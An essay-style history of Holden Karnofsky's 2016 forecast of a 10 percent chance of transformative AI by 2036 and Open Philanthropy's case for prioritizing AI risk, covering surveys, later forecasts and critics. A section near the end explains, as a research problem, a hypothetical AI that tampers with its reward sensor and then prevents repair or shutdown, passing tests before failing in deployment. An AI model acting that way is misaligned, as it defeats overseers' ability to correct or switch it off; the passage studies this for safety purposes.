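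As in his 2014 post, *robust* means unlikely to change much with more information. Someone might assign a 50 percent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a tennis player they have never heard of winning a match. An hour of reading about the players could move the tennis estimate to 80 percent, but the coin estimate would stay at 50 percent.

Both claims are lower bounds, so a reader who thought the chance was 60 percent could still agree with Karnofsky. He also wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that would justify confidence about the date, and that trying to estimate it might be "an entirely futile exercise".

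### The two definitions of transformative AI

Under Karnofsky's rough definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a detailed definition with three tests. AI is transformative if it passes any one of them:

- **Science:** AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
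- **Jobs:** AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages. They could do this without help and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- **AI technology:** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The science and jobs tests concern what AI could do, so AI could pass them even if people kept working alongside it. Karnofsky thought anything that passed a test would quite likely fit the rough definition too, though neither definition strictly implies the other. His forecast uses the detailed definition.

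Other writers had used more demanding terms. Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Artificial general intelligence* would match people at every intellectual task. *High-level machine intelligence*, a term from surveys, would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical worker. AI could be transformative without meeting any of these definitions. A system that read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities. None of these terms, including transformative AI, requires the system to be conscious.

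Karnofsky (2016) noted one exception to this ordering in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the footnoted copy of the post. A superintelligence might not meet the detailed definition if it cost more than human workers. He considered this minor because computing usually gets cheaper fairly quickly.

The looser term gives the forecast more ways to come true but also makes it harder to judge. Nobody can fully apply the science test until people agree on what drove the transition, which might take decades.

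Some people told Karnofsky that such an extreme claim needed extremely strong evidence. He partly agreed, but replied that two such transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Two in 10,000 years implies a 0.4 percent chance per 20 years, and one in 300 years implies about 7 percent. The historical record is therefore compatible with quite different starting probabilities, and it is no particular reason to expect AI to cause the next transition.

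### Expert surveys and the computing power of the brain

Karnofsky began with surveys of AI experts, which he thought readers would expect, although he gave them little weight. Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the surveys for Open Philanthropy and judged that most had serious flaws (Muehlhauser 2016). Their participants mostly weren't AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or hadn't been chosen by an objective standard. The exception was the TOP100 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Beckstead had cited to Berger in 2014. Müller and Bostrom had also asked each researcher for the year by which they saw a given probability of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that no major disruption held up science.

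| Probability | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The mean and median dates the researchers gave for a 10 percent chance of the milestone both fell before 2036. A straight line between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates gives a chance of about 12 percent by 2036 using the means and 28 percent using the medians. The milestone they were asked about is also mostly harder to reach than transformative AI.

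Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the top of their heads, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates could be too early, because people who bother to answer may be unusually enthusiastic, or too late, because researchers who extrapolated from past progress may have ignored how fast the field was growing. DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI had all started since 2010, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion.

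Muehlhauser raised a worry that seems more damaging, which is that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may name a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems rash and a later one overconfident. In a collection of published forecasts, the median date for human-level AI seemed to have moved about one year later with each calendar year. If forecasters were simply choosing a date that felt comfortably far off, their answers contained very little information about AI.

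The other standard approach was to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer could match it at a reasonable price. Under one method, such computing power already cost about $3 an hour. Under another, AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour at some point between 2027 and 2055. Muehlhauser put very little weight on these estimates. Figures for the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain years earlier, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived in the wild and helped other robots build a home.

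These estimates also weren't independent of the surveys. The best-known ones had circulated for years, and many of the experts had probably seen them.

### Recent results and the case for general methods

Karnofsky gave more weight to an argument about how AI research makes progress. Many people he talked to assumed that reading papers, designing experiments and handling objects would each need its own kind of algorithm. If they were right, researchers would need a very large number of separate insights. Others thought that a few general methods might work for almost everything, perhaps because the brain itself reuses a small set of algorithms. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both views, but that recent progress in deep learning had strengthened the case for general methods. Daniel Dewey listed the main results, leaving out some that impressed the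 public more than researchers, such as self-driving cars:

- **Images:** In a yearly contest on the ImageNet collection of photos, a program got five guesses at what each photo showed. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, against 5.1 percent for a trained person.
- **Speech:** On a standard set of recorded phone calls, transcription errors fell from about 24 percent to 16 percent in 2011, when researchers switched to deep learning, and to about 8 percent by 2015.
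- **Atari:** In 2015 one method learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people, with no special tuning for each game.
- **Go:** AlphaGo beat a professional in 8 of 10 games in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in 4 of 5 games in March 2016.

Karnofsky noted in footnotes that the image programs did poorly on pictures very unlike those in the contest, and that the Atari researchers had trained a separate copy of their system for each game. He said a single copy able to play them all would have been far more impressive.

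Unlike most paid work and most science, all these tasks also come with a score or a correct answer, so a program can practice on them millions of times. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI, though he didn't argue that the results were already close to it.

### Past false alarms

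AI researchers had made bold predictions before, and some people told Karnofsky to heavily discount new ones. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and concluded that hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

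Other famous examples were weaker. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, which were useful commercial programs for narrow tasks.

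Karnofsky concluded that forecasts had overestimated AI progress during at least one period. He thought researchers were likely to be overenthusiastic about their own field, so their claims should be discounted somewhat, but that the history of past forecasts gave little reason to discount them further. He admitted a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts too.

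One of Muehlhauser's findings seems less reassuring. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 percent expected them within 20 to 50 years. By 2022, all of that 59 percent had been wrong. So the optimism went well beyond a few pioneers who liked publicity, though the survey was taken during the period of hype that Muehlhauser had identified.

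The other finding concerns the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the time in 1965. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus's criticisms had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, yet AI researchers hardly responded to them. If the best critic of an overconfident field came from outside it, a funder should be careful about relying on insiders, and Karnofsky's most important evidence came from six insiders.

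### The core open problems

The three technical advisors Karnofsky consulted most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. For several months they had been writing a document on what they called "core open problems", meaning important kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had reproduced in a machine. They also discussed research that might solve each problem. Open Philanthropy then invited them and three other early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and the six kept revising the document together.

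Karnofsky didn't publish the list, but he described his impressions of it. He thought the number of problems wasn't clearly large, though the group might easily have missed some. Many might have overlapping solutions, and more work on deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required a long series of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain. The group's opinions pointed to at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

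He had also learned to distrust his own sense of what would be hard for AI. His advisors convinced him that once a system has a good model of a problem and a way to judge solutions, coming up with creative ideas is no longer a major challenge, even though creativity seemed mysterious and very human to him. Commentators had already called some of AlphaGo's moves creative.

As he acknowledged, this exercise was both the most important part of his case and the hardest for readers to check. Even if he had published the list, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it was complete or how hard each item was. He thought they would have to become experts, or get to know some experts very well, to reach his view. He had discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers and saw few signs that they thought the conclusions unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential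 and often short.

The six were also an unusual group. Karnofsky called his three main advisors close friends and acknowledged that they weren't representative. Anyone willing to spend months on speculative work that wouldn't help their career probably already thought that powerful AI might come soon. Failing to find an obstacle is also weak evidence when nobody knows all the steps involved.

Still, they were right about the importance of *unsupervised learning*, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labeled. Karnofsky named it as a problem that might prove very difficult and cause a dramatic slowdown. Instead, it became the basis of the AI boom, as language models gained most of their abilities by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, which needs no labels.

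### Why Karnofsky thought this was not Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had spent years criticizing arguments that depend on tiny, made-up probabilities, including arguments about AI, and he knew readers would remember. He still rejected the move from "I can't prove that this is very unlikely" to "this is reasonably likely". He thought his forecast was different for two main reasons.

One was that his inquiry could have lowered the number. He would have given a much lower probability if his advisors had found more core problems or more varied ones, or if they had given lower odds themselves. To a lesser extent, he would have changed his mind if the surveys had pointed to much later dates or if computers had clearly been decades away from matching the brain's processing power.

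The other was that 10 percent was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities. He gave two examples of developments that might have looked about as likely before anyone investigated, but to which he assigned 5 percent or less over the same 20 years:

- Meat grown from stem cells competes with traditional meat in the market.
- A company brings to market a cancer drug that works against a broad range of cancers and is about as effective as Gleevec, a celebrated leukemia drug.

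(He excluded cases in which AI was the main cause of the breakthrough.)

This defense answers the original charge well, but it covers only the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky still needed to argue separately that its arrival would be dangerous and that grants could help.

The claim that the inquiry could have lowered the number is weaker, because its strength depends on how likely that was. Suppose a reader starts at 5 percent and then learns that the six researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more. If the researchers would have said this 90 percent of the time when transformative AI really was coming by 2036, and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, the reader should move to about 19 percent. If they were so optimistic that they would have said it 70 percent of the time even when it wasn't coming, the reader should move only to about 6 percent. Karnofsky knew the researchers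 well enough to have an opinion about which case was closer to the truth, but his readers didn't.

The comparisons have a similar problem, because a short list of obstacles can mean either that a goal is near or that people don't understand it well. Karnofsky could name several difficult steps on the way to cultured meat, some involving slow experiments and regulators, but he and his advisors couldn't name any steps for AI that would clearly take that long. People know what meat is, so they can list what it takes to make it, but in 2016 nobody knew what it took to make a machine that could do science.

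Karnofsky also wrote that he could find no solid justification for going below 10 percent, but in the same post he wrote that there was "no solid basis" for any estimate. Together, these statements make 10 percent a default that others have to argue down, and he never fully explained why the default should be 10 percent rather than, say, 3 percent. He had good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but the exact threshold owed a lot to his advisors' intuitions.

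### Open Philanthropy's later forecasts

Open Philanthropy later tried to put the question on firmer ground. The definitions in these forecasts differ somewhat, but the year 2036 keeps coming up:

| Year | Forecast | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | About 15% |
| 2021 | "Semi-informative priors" report | 8% |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% |
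| 2022 | Cotra | About 35% |
| 2025 | Karnofsky | More than 50% |

The 8 percent figure, which Karnofsky reported on his blog Cold Takes, didn't depend on anyone's opinion of deep learning. The report based it mainly on the short history of AI research and the rapid rise in investment. Someone who couldn't consult Karnofsky's friends could therefore have come close to his forecast of at least 10 percent.

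Cotra's 2020 model, known as Biological Anchors, was the most detailed attempt. She estimated how much computation training a transformative system would take, using several comparisons with the brain and evolution, and then worked out when somebody could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged in 2026 that she had been right about the importance of computing power and fairly accurate about how much companies would spend. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result with less computation. She had assumed about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent.

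Mostly because of this number, and partly because of smaller errors, the model assumed that effective computing power grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, when the actual factor was about 10.7. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. With corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on.

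By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040, partly because she no longer thought AI had to automate all of science to be transformative. Automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up everything else.

Other forecasters did worse. In a 2022 tournament, *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave only a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They also gave a 50 percent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but in a follow-up survey only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. The two questions used different definitions, and the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, a commenter recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's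 past AI beliefs*, whereas Cotra's model had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025.

Some people close to Open Philanthropy had made bolder forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord reported asking eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, for their median dates for AGI in 2017. The middle of their answers was 2034.

### The three tests in late 2026

AI has probably not passed any of Karnofsky's three tests as of December 2026, with a little over nine years left in the forecast period. It has come closest on science.

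AI has solved famous mathematics problems that had been open for decades. The leading systems can also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and much of AI research is work of this kind.

But the science test requires AI to develop a technology that transforms the world, doing *everything* scientists do without help, so proving a theorem, however famous, doesn't meet it. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, since a computer can check a proof, while testing a new drug takes a laboratory and patients. According to Astral Codex Ten, one group of forecasters guessed that AI would have to complete tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development, and in 2026 that process had barely begun to have effects.

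AI is further from passing the jobs test. A large share of the world's jobs in 2016 involved physical work such as farming, building and cleaning, which language models can't do. AI could pass more easily on wages, because office work pays better than most manual work. AI has not come close to replacing workers in general, but this is only indirect evidence, since the test concerns what AI could do at a reasonable cost, and employers may take years to use what is already possible.

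More than a billion people use AI, and governments worry about AI-assisted hacking and weapons, but none of this yet amounts to a new industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 report used a stricter standard, under which transformative AI must be able to raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that the economy was still growing at 2 or 3 percent, and said that by this standard he still expected transformative AI only around 2045.

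In his own 2016 prediction, Muehlhauser was confident that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He had suggested defining it as a machine that could match the typical worker in 95 percent of occupations, at up to 10,000 times the cost, and by that definition his prediction was correct.

### What one outcome can show about a probability

Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. That estimate is compatible with either outcome, so whether transformative AI arrives by then would not show whether he was right.

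The outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. If three people had given transformative AI by 2036 probabilities of 1 percent, exactly 10 percent and 50 percent, the 10 percent forecaster would have given its arrival ten times as much probability as the first and a fifth as much as the third. If it didn't arrive, the 1 percent forecaster would have given that result 99 percent and the 10 percent forecaster 90 percent, a ratio of only 1.1. Its arrival would therefore count much more against people who dismissed the possibility than its absence would count in their favor.

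It takes many forecasts to check whether the events someone gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Out of 100 independent events that each have a 10 percent chance, anywhere from about 4 to 16 could easily happen. If the true chance were 5 percent, the range would be about 1 to 9. These ranges overlap, so even 100 forecasts might not show whether Karnofsky can tell 5 percent from 10. Open Philanthropy later commissioned many forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed a set of 111 questions on AI, of which 69 had an answer by June 2023. Most of these questions covered much shorter periods than 20 years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts over ten years or more and found that people had often stated them too vaguely to score.

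Karnofsky's own estimate has since risen from 10 percent to 50 percent. This is a mild sign that 10 percent was too low in 2016, assuming his current view is right. A sound 10 percent estimate should rise to 50 percent at most one time in five, because half of the events that reach 50 percent should happen, and only 10 percent should happen overall.

His reasons for the forecast have held up well. He argued that a few general methods might be enough and that nobody had found a clear barrier to deep learning. Companies have since built systems that write, program and prove theorems, largely by extending deep learning. In a reply to Yudkowsky's 2025 post, one commenter called this part of the 2016 case "pretty prescient". The journalist Dylan Matthews once thought that people like Chris Olah were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI, but in *The AI people have been right a lot*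 he admitted that the bet had succeeded more than he could have imagined.

Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been much too long, that they had determined its funding, and that conceding a 10 percent chance by 2036 was no excuse. He compared the situation to a ship that has hit an iceberg. While one person shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit announces a 10 percent chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

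Karnofsky replied on the Less Wrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he now put the probability of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50 percent, so it might be fair to call his earlier timelines bad. But he thought that good decisions don't always require good predictions. A trader can know that a stock is worth buying without working out the exact odds of every future price. He said a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

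This answer is convincing on whether to make AI risk a priority, since the lower bound was enough to decide that, but less convincing on how quickly to act. A funder who sees a 10 percent chance within 20 years can reasonably spend several years hiring staff and training researchers, but may not have time for that if it puts the chance at 40 percent.

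## The 2016 case for making AI risk a priority

In the spring of 2016, Open Philanthropy decided to give AI risk more attention than anything else it worked on. Karnofsky (2016) announced the plan on 29 April in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. He gave his reasons in a long post in May.

Karnofsky measured the commitment in senior staff time because Open Philanthropy had less of it to spare than money. Daniel Dewey would work on AI full time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who normally worked across many causes, would each give it a significant part of their year. Biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare each had a target of at least $10 million in grants, but AI had no target. Karnofsky saw few AI projects that were ready for funding, and he wanted to lay the groundwork for giving more later.

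Karnofsky expected that prioritizing AI risk would leave staff less time to choose new causes, improve their cost-effectiveness estimates and publish their work. Open Philanthropy set no goal for scientific research that year, partly for the same reason. He usually preferred causes that had plenty of ready projects and needed little staff time, and AI was the opposite. He promised to review the decision in about a year.

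In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported that work on AI had not forced staff to cut or suspend any other top priority, and that they would continue in the same way. They couldn't yet point to any tangible impact. AI had received about $11 million in grants, less than any of the three causes with targets. Staff had spent less time than planned on their cost-effectiveness estimates, though AI may not have been the reason, since separating from GiveWell was taking longer than expected.

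### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had prepared readers for a decision like this in April, in Open Philanthropy's *Hits-based Giving*. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, just as a few investments account for most of a venture capital fund's profits. A funder who believes this should accept many failures, and Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

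He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising.

Karnofsky's historical examples included Katharine McCormick, who is credited as the sole funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that successes like hers are easier to remember than failures. But he thought she would have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in her issue even before her gift, so he hadn't picked her from thousands of forgotten donors.

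The comparison with venture capital works best when a funder makes many unrelated grants. If each grant has an independent 10 percent chance of a huge success, 10 grants have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one, and 22 grants have a 90 percent chance. Grants on AI risk aren't independent, because most of them can succeed only if transformative AI arrives and turns out to be dangerous, so all 22 could easily fail. Hits-based giving is therefore a better argument for including AI among several causes, as Open Philanthropy did, than for funding AI alone.

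Karnofsky also listed rules he thought suited GiveWell but would rule out the biggest successes. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He thought an excellent grant would often look poorly supported and overconfident to outsiders, and he admitted that the outsiders might sometimes be right.

This makes it hard for an outsider to tell a brilliant grant from a foolish one. Karnofsky answered that a funder can still behave in ways that arrogant people don't, by stating its doubts, studying the best arguments against its ideas and never deceiving anyone. These are good habits, but a funder with all of them can still be wrong about AI.

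In 2011 Karnofsky warned donors not to take rough expected-value estimates literally. In 2016 he still thought precise estimates were often impossible, so he suggested looking at importance, neglectedness and tractability, and at a project's best and worst plausible results. A newer version of the 2016 essay, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, comes closer to the 2011 warning. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and they see this as a practical reason to favor less risky grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper.

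### Importance: misuse, accidents and lost jobs

Karnofsky expected AI to do far more good than harm, for example by improving medical diagnosis and speeding up science. But he saw two ways transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe.

*Misuse risk* is the danger that people use AI for bad ends. An authoritarian government or a terrorist group might use it to develop another very powerful technology. Karnofsky called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it could be permanent.

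*Accident risk* is the danger that an AI system pursues a goal nobody intended. Programmers may specify a goal that differs from the one they intend, or a system may fail to detect that its situation has changed. Harmful behavior may also be hard to spot in a very capable system, because harmful plans and clever ones can both look strange. Some failures might appear only in complicated real situations, after the system has passed its tests. If several institutions were racing to release powerful systems, they might not take the time to check for these problems.

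His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but that it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal, given the stakes. The people he talked to disagreed widely about the size of this risk, and he could imagine changing his own mind within a year or so.

Karnofsky also considered economic disruption. Automation might leave many people with worse jobs and increase inequality. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on this because he expected the disruption to develop gradually, do less damage in the worst case, and get more attention from others.

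He concluded that AI was an outlier in importance, with far higher stakes than anything Open Philanthropy had taken on in US policy. In his view, the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a 90 percent discount, reflecting a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He couldn't think of any other development as likely to change the world as much in that time, with such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes.

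### How larger stakes can outweigh the discount

A comparison with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a funder can spend the same amount on a policy reform or on AI risk, and measures the results in years of healthy life:

| | Policy reform | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem arises within 20 years | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that it then causes the harm | 100% | 5% |
| Healthy years lost if it does | 1 million | 40 billion |
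| Share of the expected harm the program prevents | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Healthy years gained in expectation | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The AI program would gain 200,000 healthy years, or 20,000 after the 10 percent discount, which is still twice as many as the policy reform. The harm is 40,000 times as large, which outweighs both the small chance that the harm happens and the tiny share of it that the program prevents. This isn't Pascal's mugging, because the table excludes future generations and its overall chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent.

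However, this result depends heavily on how much the AI program is assumed to reduce the risk. If the program prevents 1 in 100,000 of the expected harm instead of 1 in 10,000, it gains only 2,000 healthy years, far fewer than the policy reform. Nobody could have said in 2016 which figure was closer to the truth. The program might also raise the risk. If it has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 part in 10,000 and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain is again only 2,000 healthy years.

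In such a calculation, the estimate of how much a grant achieves is probably weaker than the 10 percent forecast, which Karnofsky had defended at length. Cutting the forecast to 5 percent would only halve the result, while reasonable people could disagree about a grant's effect by a factor of 10 or 100. The case therefore depended heavily on whether there was useful work to fund.

### Neglectedness: who was paying for what

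Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, but very little of this money went toward reducing its risks. Few organizations worked on the risks, and most of those that did had ties to effective altruism. Some could have used much more money. Few of the staff at these organizations had experience in mainstream AI research.

Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to lead the work on these problems, but he thought their field gave them little reason to. Many strong academics had applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, and some private labs had expressed informal interest, but he still saw little dedicated technical work relative to the number of open questions.

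He saw a similar gap in policy. He wanted institutions to work through different ways transformative AI might arrive, identify early signs of each, and consider how governments and companies should react. They could start with questions about surveillance and drones.

Elon Musk was the only other large private funder Karnofsky knew of, and Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky expected it to work on the risks too. Government funders had some interest but seemed heavily constrained. Other individual donors gave less or worked on different parts of the problem.

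At least one outside observer agreed with this assessment. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article for people who follow philanthropy, described AI risk as a worthwhile opportunity for private donors because little other money was available and companies seeking profits were likely to rush ahead with development.

### Tractability: could anyone do useful work yet?

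Karnofsky had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but his biggest doubt was whether anyone could do much about it. He thought transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away. He had given significant weight to the argument that by the time it arrived, people would build AI so differently that early technical work would be irrelevant.

The first of his two reasons for changing his mind was his new forecast. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its designers would be more likely to use methods related to those of 2016. So early work could be worth doing in case AI came soon, even if it would be useless in most futures.

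Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research project has a 20 percent chance of being useful if transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 1 percent chance if it arrives later. If early arrival has a 10 percent chance, the project's overall chance of being useful is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9 percent. About two-thirds of that comes from the early scenario, even though early arrival is much less likely than late arrival.

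Karnofsky's second reason was that he had talked to more people about specific technical problems and now thought there was a lot of work worth doing no matter when transformative AI arrived. His advisors had already recommended some of these problems in 2015, such as designing systems that learn what people value. Others included keeping systems from taking actions with unreasonably far-reaching effects. He also mentioned an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano had described in a series of blog posts.

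Even if none of this work directly made a future system safe, it might lead to better techniques or give new researchers something concrete to work on. Karnofsky thought a larger group of people with strong technical backgrounds would be valuable later, however their first projects turned out. He argued that philanthropists are especially good at supporting a field slowly as it grows, and Open Philanthropy already took the same approach to immigration policy.

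This argument is plausible, but it makes failure hard to detect. A funder who supports research to build up a field can call it a success as long as people keep entering the field, even if the researchers don't solve the problem they are working on. Karnofsky partly guarded against this by saying that the field would grow best if its members did good and plausibly useful work.

He was more hesitant about policy. He thought regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do more harm than good, because it might slow useful systems that posed few risks or drive research abroad. People paid by Open Philanthropy to study misuse would also have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. Still, the subject was already getting attention, so he was interested in funding careful public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts concluded that they shouldn't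 for the foreseeable future.

In the end he rated AI's importance "extremely high", its neglectedness "high" and its tractability only "reasonable".

### A system that takes control of its own reward

Karnofsky explained one of the research problems in more detail for readers without a technical background. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that a system receives from its surroundings. DeepMind's Atari program received the game score as its reward and learned which buttons to press to raise it. The programmers wanted the program to play well, and a high score was a good measure of that because the program could affect the score only by playing.

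A more capable system with access to the outside world might find a way to alter the sensor that reports its score. Suppose perfect play earns 500 points an hour, but the sensor can display up to a million. By altering the sensor, the system could collect the maximum all the time without playing. It would lose this reward if anyone repaired the sensor or switched the system off, so it would earn more by preventing that for as long as possible.

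The system would be working as programmed, since the programmers asked for the largest possible reward and it found a correct way to get it. The behavior might not appear until the system could model the world well enough to discover the trick and carry it out, so the system could pass every laboratory test and still fail after its release.

Researchers would therefore have to design a system that pursues a real goal in the world, such as playing well, which it can observe only indirectly. Punishing the system for tampering would not be enough, because the punishment would also reach it through a signal it might learn to control.

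GiveWell's 2015 overview had listed reward tampering among the reasons people might not lose control of AI, since a system that tampered with its rewards might leave the world's resources alone. Karnofsky's example shows why that is only partly reassuring. Even a system with a corrupted reward, which has no use for factories, may have a use for anything that prevents people from switching it off.

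### Conversations with 25 AI researchers

Before announcing the decision, staff spent a couple of months contacting AI researchers they didn't know well and made a particular effort to find skeptics. They asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky published his reasons. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at leading institutions.

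They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time thinking about the risks of advanced AI, but those who had views generally seemed to support Open Philanthropy's goals. This made Karnofsky slightly more optimistic about the cause.

"Slightly" seems right. He acknowledged that a couple of the researchers were highly skeptical and that a few prominent people who might have been skeptical declined to talk. If "a couple" means two, 8 percent of the 25 were highly skeptical. If all ten of the missing researchers were also highly skeptical, the figure for the whole group would be 12 out of 35, or 34 percent. The true figure was probably in between, since people also turn down meetings because they are busy.

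The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, readers couldn't check what anyone had said. The researchers also knew they were talking to a potential funder. And someone who has barely thought about a question can be friendly toward work on it without being a good judge of whether it will help. Still, the conversations suggested that Open Philanthropy could fund work in this area without the whole profession turning against it, which mattered for Karnofsky's plans.

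### Karnofsky's reservations

Karnofsky listed his doubts at the end of the post. He thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to help. Publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate and alarming news stories, and more of these might lead governments to regulate too early. AI researchers who opposed such rules might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Funding research that leading scientists considered misguided could also persuade them that the whole subject was unserious.

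He also thought the money might achieve nothing. The technology might be too far off and too poorly understood for anyone to make useful plans, or catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent. Several well-funded labs had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and they might do all the necessary work themselves. He worried that he and his advisors were reinforcing each other's views.

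To reduce the risk of doing harm, he planned mainly to work closely with both AI researchers and the people most worried about AI. He also planned to get a lot of advice before making major grants, keep mentioning AI's benefits, and prefer work that would be useful under many different assumptions.

Karnofsky worried about harm from publicity and regulation, both of which might slow AI down, but he didn't discuss the chance that his grants would speed it up. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them more useful, so it might help companies build and sell powerful systems sooner.

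### What critics said at the time

Some critics objected to supporters multiplying probabilities by stakes. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google. When Matthews raised doubts about AI risk, people told him that even a minuscule chance of reducing it was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

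Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses an example that shows the problem. If 10⁵² people could live in the future, a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁷ saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, while one that lowers it by 1 in 10⁶⁵ saves a ten-trillionth of a life. Nobody can tell which probability is correct, yet the donor's decision depends on it. This objection applied less to Karnofsky's case, since he relied on neither 10⁵² future people nor a minuscule chance of catastrophe. But he too had no way to measure how much a grant would lower the risk.

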